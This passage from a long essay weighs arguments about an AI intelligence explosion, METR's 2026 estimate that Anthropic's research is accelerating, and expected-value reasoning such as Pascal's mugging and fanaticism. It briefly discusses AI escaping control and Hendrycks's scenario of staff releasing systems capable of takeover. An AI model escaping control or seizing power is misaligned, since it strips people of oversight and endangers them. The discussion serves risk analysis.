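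In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 for r and considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. These correspond to a central value of 0.17 for e and a range from −1.5 to 0.72. They held the supply of computing power fixed and assumed that returns would worsen as software neared its limits. On those assumptions, they estimated about a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten.

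So the best estimates fall on both sides of the line between explosion and slowdown, and the data behind them come from chess engines and image classifiers. Lewis (2026) also argues, in *General capability*, that nobody has a scale for AI on which one extra unit of A always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for heat. The choice of scale affects e. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so measuring progress by the logarithm instead of A changes e from 0 to −1 with no change in the machines. An estimate of e therefore applies to one particular measure, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed test score, and people shouldn't extend it to intelligence in general.

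### Growth has sped up before

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that more people have more ideas and that, for most of history, better technology meant food for more people. The percentage growth rate of population should then be proportional to population size, which is the equation with e equal to 1. Estimates of world population fit this reasonably well from a million years ago until about 1960.

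Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500 their technology and population density ranked in the same order as their size, with the Old World first and Tasmania last.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar equation, with random shocks, to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. His median path reached infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. When he let production use up natural resources in the model, a boom could end in a collapse. Hanson instead describes the same history as a few jumps between periods of steady exponential growth. On either reading, growth has accelerated greatly before, and people who rule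 out a large acceleration have to explain why.

But hyperbolic curves have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so extra output stopped producing more people and the acceleration ended. Population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to below 1 percent.

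Believers in an explosion reply that AI would restore the missing link between output and the number of researchers, because a company can turn money into more AI researchers by building data centres. I. J. Good's cycle is the same as Kremer's, with machines in place of children. This is a good reply, but history only supports the claim that growth accelerates when higher output leads to more researchers. It doesn't show whether AI systems are good enough researchers for the comparison to apply.

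### Harder ideas and slow steps

The main historical evidence against the explosion comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). Moore's law held for decades, but keeping it going came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, the paper estimates that the output of each unit of research effort halves about every 13 years. Its economy-wide figures correspond to an r of roughly 0.3, and so to an e of about −2. If AI research behaved like research in general, the explosion would die out.

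Part of that decline may not apply to machines. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cites work by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the decline to a change in who does research. The average researcher's ability fell by some 48 percent as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so adding more of them wouldn't lower the average in the same way. Halving the decline still leaves a slowdown for the economy as a whole.

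In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) treats an intelligence explosion as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Besides ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits, he notes that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. The chess example is weaker than it looks because every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Lewis's point about scales therefore weakens this argument too. Thorstad's demand for evidence of *sustained* acceleration is harder to answer, since a few fast doublings followed by a plateau would not be enough for either extreme forecast.

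Bottlenecks are the other standard objection. If AI makes 90 percent of the steps in a research project instantaneous and the remaining 10 percent take as long as before, the project runs only ten times faster, however capable the AI is. The slow steps might be experiments, chip manufacturing, or a manager's approval. Sytsma describes two earlier economic studies that reached cautious conclusions for related reasons. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that AI could sharply increase innovation, but that any continuing need for people at some stage might cap growth. Nordhaus concluded that unbounded growth was not imminent.

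Sytsma's own simulations compare an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them. Between 2025 and 2045, the economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. The median difference was lower, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth raised the average. The advantage reached 25 points or more when agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, and was much smaller with partial automation. As with the project above, nearly all the acceleration comes from removing the last human steps, so it is hard to infer the effect of full automation from the effect of automating half the work.

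In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy, which they expect AI to transform over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and working routines around it. In medicine, transport and other fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns add further delay.

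The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that its present limits no longer matter. The two sides are partly describing different settings. Hospitals and factories adopt technology slowly, but an AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade anyone else to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is therefore strong against sudden abundance everywhere, but weaker against a sudden acceleration inside one laboratory, where the constraint would be experiments and computing power.

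### Pinker and Alexander on extrapolating intelligence

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and gave his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered them one by one in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

Pinker's first objection was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and superintelligence. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, is limited by what it knows, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

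Alexander replied that he did not need a grand theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics better, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He reminded Pinker that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop failing at simple arithmetic. Alexander accepted that progress must level off eventually, but said that nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just short of human level.

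He had made that case at greater length in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about S-shaped curves, which rise exponentially and then flatten. Year after year, forecasters wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power and the fall in birth rates were about to level off. Early in 2026 a team at the Wharton business school predicted that METR's measure of AI would level off too, and the next model overshot their curve. Alexander also noted that the airspeed record did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when ramjets reached their limits and nobody wanted to pay for anything faster.

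He recommended that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend use *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives a median of seven more years and a 22 percent chance of less than two. The 22 percent comes from the same formula that Sevilla and Erdil used for earthquakes, 1 − 1/(1 + 2/7) = 0.22. The rule also gives an even chance that the trend ends before 2033, so it doesn't support predictions that progress will stop next year or continue indefinitely.

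Alexander says the series must pass human level, but his argument doesn't fully establish this. A series can keep rising without passing a fixed limit, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never pass 1, and not knowing where the limit is doesn't show that it is high. But results now largely support his conclusion, at least in mathematics. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions with a million-dollar reward for each. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which human mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Nobody can now claim that AI's limit in mathematics is just below what people can do unaided.

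Pinker's point about observation still holds, because a drug, unlike a proof, needs a laboratory, and reasoning can't replace a three-year trial. But the point concerns only speed in certain fields, so Alexander can accept it without giving up his conclusion. Pinker answered at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) credits Pinker with calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir and Alexander's odds of extinction "moods with decimal points".

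*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues that the best arguments against imminent superintelligence dispute how fast and how far AI will go, but not the direction. Sceptics conceded much less a few years ago. Still, agreement on the direction is compatible with anything from the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to a takeoff next year.

### The evidence of 2026

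*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main yardstick, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

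Williams notes that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable part of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

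A positive e would shorten the doubling time, but so would a one-time improvement in training methods that raised c and left e alone. With a positive e, the doubling time should keep shrinking, so a single drop from seven months to three or four can't distinguish the two. The measure is also narrow. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often post the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, when it measures software tasks.

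Whether AI is speeding up AI research is a separate question, which METR studied at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

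According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

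Reactions went well beyond the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the point in dispute. Doubling the pace of research once is a change in c. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the work, and one year at about twice the old speed can't show that it will.

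A year earlier, El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained no instance of what Good described and no bend in the curve. The curve has since bent, but El Louadi's narrower claim that no system has shown sustained and *autonomous* self-improvement still holds. METR's estimate concerns AI that helps human researchers. Under the bottleneck argument, such help could double the pace of progress and still leave AI far from being able to improve itself without humans.

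### What a break would look like in the economy

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has had relatively little effect on the labour market so far, even though its use has grown rapidly. They suggest that the effects may stay small, or that a much larger change may only be starting.

Their model shows what would have to be true of AI in each case. The gain in productivity is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of all work that AI can affect, the share of that work people do with AI, and the gain on each task. They set values for mid-2026 and for three scenarios in 2030, but don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

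| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithmic) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product | about 0.5% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 24% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Extra investment lifts GDP somewhat above the product of the three. The 2026 column explains much of the puzzle. If AI touches 14 percent of work and people use it for a tenth of that, its contribution so far is about half a percent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the statistics. Horizons on software tasks could grow tenfold without changing that figure much if adoption stayed the same.

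A break as large as the one in the extreme scenario would be unmistakable. By 2030 in that scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year instead of the 2 percent assumed without AI. The US economy last grew that fast during the Second World War. By 2030 in the scenario, labour's share of income has also fallen from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five workers in office and professional jobs is unemployed. Wages in those jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher. But almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. Growth in 2026 is ordinary in all three, so observing ordinary growth that year is hardly evidence for any of them, including the view that AI will change little.

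Even the extreme scenario contains no intelligence explosion. Its growth comes from AI doing work that people do now. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to productivity in every scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say that their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce runaway growth and probably understates the effect of faster research. The model also excludes advances in robots and stops at 2030. AI companies are therefore a better place than GDP to look first for an intelligence explosion, particularly for progress that keeps accelerating when spending on computing power and staff does not.

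### Speed without direction

The growth equation doesn't determine whether A is good or bad for anyone. A positive e would support the claim, shared by both extreme arguments, that the future will come quickly and differ enormously from the past. The argument for abundance also requires that powerful AI will do what people want, and that its benefits will reach them even as income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. The argument for extinction requires that such systems will pursue aims incompatible with human survival and that nobody will be able to stop them. Growth models can't establish either set of premises. Sytsma assumes that AI is safe in the fast-growing economy, and Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks.

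Speed affects how plausible the two premises are. When generations of AI follow each other more quickly, developers have less time to find faults in one system before it helps build the next, which makes catastrophe more plausible. Abundance doesn't depend on speed in the same way, because a cure for cancer would still be valuable if it came in 2060, though Andreessen would count the deaths in the meantime as a harm caused by the delay.

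A boom would not show which premise was true. In the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, as Pinker recounts it, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills everyone.

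## How an extreme outcome comes to dominate expected value

Even if AI transforms the world within a few decades, it doesn't follow that this prospect should govern what people do now. The last step of both extreme arguments is the claim that it should, which depends on how expected value treats very large stakes.

A vaccination programme that is certain to save a million people has an expected value of a million lives. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all eight billion people alive has an expected value of eight million lives, so it ranks higher, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Even if its chance were 1 in 8,000, its expected value would equal that of the vaccination programme. If future people also count, the number of lives at stake can be far larger than eight billion.

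### One calculation, two conclusions

One of the largest stakes on record comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many worthwhile lives go unlived while humanity delays settling space. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. Across all those stars, the computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ lives go unlived for each century of delay, or about 10²⁹ per second.

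Even if simulations don't count as people, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star.

These figures seem to support settling space as quickly as possible. A slight improvement in technology that brought settlement forward by one second would create trillions of lives, and Bostrom notes that few other good causes could compete with that.

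He then adds the risk that humanity never settles space at all. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A year's delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses everything. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years.

Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions. He concludes that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should simply "minimize existential risk". Existential risk here means the risk that something wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. The calculation gives a reason to hurry but a much stronger reason to prioritize safety, because hurrying only changes when a very long future starts.

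But the case for safety supports slowing AI only if delay reduces existential risk. On the figures above, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than one in a billion. If it raises the risk, perhaps by leaving people without AI's help against an engineered plague, the same reasoning favours moving faster. The size of the future makes existential risk overwhelmingly important, but it doesn't help determine whether delay would raise or lower that risk, and nobody can estimate the effect of a year's delay to within one in a billion.

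The result also depends on giving distant lives full weight. Bostrom says his conclusion would survive some discounting of future goods, but the discounting would have to be very mild. If value in each year counted for 1 percent less than in the year before, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because they hold that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live.

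### Counting only people alive today

Some people think that morality concerns the people who exist, and that failing to create happy people harms nobody. Bostrom also considered this *person-affecting* view in 2003. On that view, sudden extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He thought this disaster was roughly comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that some people then alive could live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. Anyone who cares about that chance has a reason to hurry, since people may die of old age first.

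Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this way of counting to AI and comes out largely in favour of speed. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x. Launching raises average life expectancy if

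(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", at a present rate of 170,000 people a day. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

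The 97 percent figure is the break-even point in a model where the only choices are to proceed now or never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, the best delay is usually a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For many of the model settings he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

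Concern for people alive today can also be a reason not to accelerate AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Häggström calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he is 65.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and each death counts equally, a year's delay must lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. When Bostrom counted all possible future people, the threshold was one in a billion. He used expected value both times, and the threshold moved by a factor of several million because he changed which people he counted.

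### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward is worth a finite sacrifice. A standard objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version with finite stakes, in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside this universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars.

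Yudkowsky wrote the mugger's number with four arrows. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, 7.6 trillion layers tall. In common formal versions of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of its shortest description. An extra arrow makes the description only slightly longer but the number of victims incomparably larger, so the probability falls far too little to offset the increase in victims.

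Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. He was concerned about an AI that calculated expected values and had no instinct to dismiss the threat.

The mugger doesn't need a threat. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and has to make Pascal an offer. He promises to come back the next day with ten times the money in the wallet, and then with 2,000 times. Pascal refuses, because he finds the larger promise even less believable than the smaller one. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise at all, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger name his price. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return he will receive 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is

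(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal loses because he commits to a probability before hearing the reward. He was right to lower his estimate as the mugger offered more cash. If he had kept lowering it at least as fast as the promised reward grew, no offer would have worked. He also places no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, and some decision rules add one to avoid this problem.

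Speyer observes in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* that the logic is the same whether a beggar offers to bring about a utopia or to prevent a catastrophe. A funding appeal that describes a limitless future and then adds "even if there's only a tiny chance" has the same structure as one that describes the end of the world.

The stake can also come from ordinary arguments about preventing extinction rather than from magic. In Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint for £2, and says the money might determine whether a vaccine against a coming plague gets made. Pascal puts the chance that the whole story is true at one in 10¹⁵. The mugger answers that if humanity escapes the plague, it could live on Earth for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time. At a century per life, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Multiplying that by Pascal's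 probability gives an average of ten lives saved for £2.

### When both extremes are possible

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that people tell the truth somewhat more often than chance. Yudkowsky had already recognized that unless the possibilities cancel exactly, even a minute difference between their tiny probabilities will determine the choice.

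Consider an action that raises the chance of an outcome worth +1,000,000 by 0.0010 and also raises the chance of an outcome worth −1,000,000 by 0.0009. Its expected value is

(0.0010 × 1,000,000) − (0.0009 × 1,000,000) = +100.

Now change 0.0009 to 0.0011:

(0.0010 × 1,000,000) − (0.0011 × 1,000,000) = −100.

A change of 0.0002 in one estimate has turned the action from clearly worthwhile to clearly harmful. If the action also brought a guaranteed benefit worth 10, the totals would be +110 and −90, so the only effect anyone could be sure of would make almost no difference.

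Nobody can measure a gap that small for an event like this. Telling a chance of 0.0009 from one of 0.0011 by counting cases, and being right about 98 percent of the time, would take around 400,000 trials, and humanity gets only one. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster gave chances of extinction that differed by 2.6 percentage points, 130 times the gap that reverses the conclusion here.

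Raising the stakes makes the decision seem far more urgent without making it any clearer which way to go. If each outcome were worth a thousand times as much, the results would be +100,000 and −100,000. Evidence about direction is more useful. If the action raised the chance of the bad outcome by only 0.0001, its expected value would be +900, and it would still be +500 if the true increase were five times as large.

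This makes the example an objection to only some arguments about AI. Faster development plausibly raises the chance of both early abundance and disaster, because the same machines would cause both. A slowdown gives researchers more time, but it may also let a less careful developer take the lead. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether some well-regarded projects reduce the danger or add to it. In cases like these, someone who multiplies a guess by an astronomical number gets a large answer that may have the wrong sign.

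The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* raises a different objection. It imagines a button with a tiny chance of solving all the world's problems and a similarly tiny chance of killing everyone, and points out that pressing it would almost certainly do neither. That is a good reason to plan for an ordinary future, but an unlikely outcome can still dominate the expected value. The essay also doesn't show that the chances are tiny for AI, because it assumes tiny chances in setting up the story.

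### Several percent is not a tiny chance

People who worry about AI usually reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

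Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is about 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal assigns to the mugger's promise in Bostrom's story. Yudkowsky later complained that people had started using "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low.

Much smaller chances can also justify precautions. Speyer puts the risk of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. Airlines train pilots for engine failures that most will never experience. In both cases, there are records of past accidents, and people understand how the precaution works. Pascal had nothing comparable to support his figure of one in 10 quadrillion, which could easily have been wrong by a factor of a million.

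Estimates of the danger from AI fall between these cases. They come from judgement, but a chance of several percent is far too large to dismiss as Pascalian. That answers the objection that the worry depends on multiplying an absurdly small chance by an absurdly large loss. Someone who gives abundance a 10 percent chance can make the same reply.

### The chance of changing the outcome

A high probability of disaster doesn't rule out a Pascal's mugging, though, as *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) shows with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a "bajillion". He replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the probability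 of hell is 50 percent, but that doesn't make it any more likely that giving him your wallet will change the outcome.

The reply fails because the wallet almost certainly won't affect the coin. For any action, the relevant quantity is

(chance of the outcome if you act − chance if you don't) × value of the outcome.

This sum counts only risks that people can change, so it gives a great deal of weight to a 1 percent risk that an inexpensive law could halve and none to a 50 percent risk that nobody can alter.

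Thornley nevertheless thinks that an individual's chance of averting an AI disaster is high enough, because almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support, since being connected to powerful people doesn't mean being able to persuade them, and everyone who wants the opposite policy is just as well connected.

A commenter on the post makes the better argument that many small contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose 10,000 people together could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each would lower it by one in a million. With eight billion people at risk, each contributor would save 8,000 lives in expectation. It would be strange to approve of the joint effort but reject every part of it as a mugging. Another commenter notes that the debate is often about what governments should do. A government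 can change the odds far more than a private citizen can, so the worry about tiny probabilities applies less to policies than to career choices.

The same reasoning applies to people who want to speed AI up. One commenter thought the investor's position was closer to the original mugging. He imagined a stranger asking the head of Microsoft for $140 billion to create God and promising that the investor will be God's boss. The investment can be credited only with making abundance more likely or bringing it sooner, however likely abundance already is.

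If 10,000 engineers bring forward by one year a world in which nobody dies, each saves about 6,200 lives on average, at 62 million deaths a year. That is a substantial achievement, and it doesn't depend on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. But if their haste also raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each engineer causes 8,000 deaths in expectation, and the net effect is negative. It would be positive if the risk rose by only half a point. The same subtraction applies to the safety workers if their projects delay cures or cause the accident they hoped to prevent.

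AI companies often say that if they stopped, a rival would build the same technology anyway. If that is true, a company's own work adds little to either the danger or the abundance, so the company can't use the rival to excuse the risk and still claim all of the benefit.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

The largest numbers in *Astronomical Waste* are counts of simulated minds, and the arithmetic would be the same if those minds were AIs with no connection to humanity. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks this is dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he claims that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

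If guaranteeing human survival lowered the chance of the blissful cosmos by one in a trillion, with 10³⁸ lives at stake in each century, the guarantee would reduce the expected number of lives by 10²⁶ per century while protecting eight billion. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk wouldn't necessarily rule out giving up the guarantee, because it refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include flourishing AIs.

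Hendrycks has less evidence that people in the industry reason this way. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5 percent or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's staff with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but these ties are very weak evidence of what anyone would gamble. A published argument by the philosopher Matthew Adelstein for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" is more relevant.

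Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, and that their ideal future might reserve a small part of the cosmos for humans. He fears they may have to choose between a future for humans and one for AIs. In his hypothetical example, the public votes to keep humans in charge, and staff who see this as a terrible loss for future AIs release systems capable of taking over.

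Effective altruists who answered him online said that their movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. An AI that escaped control would pursue arbitrary goals and might make nobody happy, including itself, so even people who hope for blissful AIs have to solve the problem of control before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a good answer to the charge that such hopes favour recklessness, but it doesn't cover the case Hendrycks describes, in which the staff believe they have already built benevolent AIs. The same critics objected that he rejects impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing merely because he dislikes its implications, a reason slave owners could also have given.

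As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes "Eigenism", in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are closely connected with. This would sharply reduce the influence of 10³⁸ strangers. But it might not stop people from gambling with extinction, because Bostrom's 2026 argument involves no future minds. Someone who cares only about their own family could still accept a large risk of losing 40 years of life each for a good chance of 1,400 years.

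## Decision rules that limit the weight of extreme outcomes

Philosophers, statisticians and legal scholars have proposed rules to stop an unlikely but enormous outcome from dominating a decision. Some weaken the upside and downside arguments equally, while others mainly weaken the upside argument.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough value is better than any modest good that is certain. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

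Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. The donor could buy bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful minds to exist. A fanatic would fund the research even if that chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

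Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism for losses as well as gains. On this view, for every bad outcome, there is some disaster so extreme that even a tiny chance of it is worse. A fanatic would therefore give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of a much better one, and would accept a guaranteed catastrophe to remove a tiny risk of a much worse one.

Most people find this absurd, but rejecting it also has consequences that are hard to accept. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates why with a story. You are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

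| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but anyone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that they could have stopped at ten billion years, with a better than 99 percent chance of getting them.

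Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three faults. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something big enough, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A *timid* theory permits refusing at least one of the devil's trades because of the slight drop in probability, however large the payoff. An *intransitive* theory ranks each ticket above the one before but doesn't rank the last above the first. They say little about intransitivity, which many philosophers consider incoherent.

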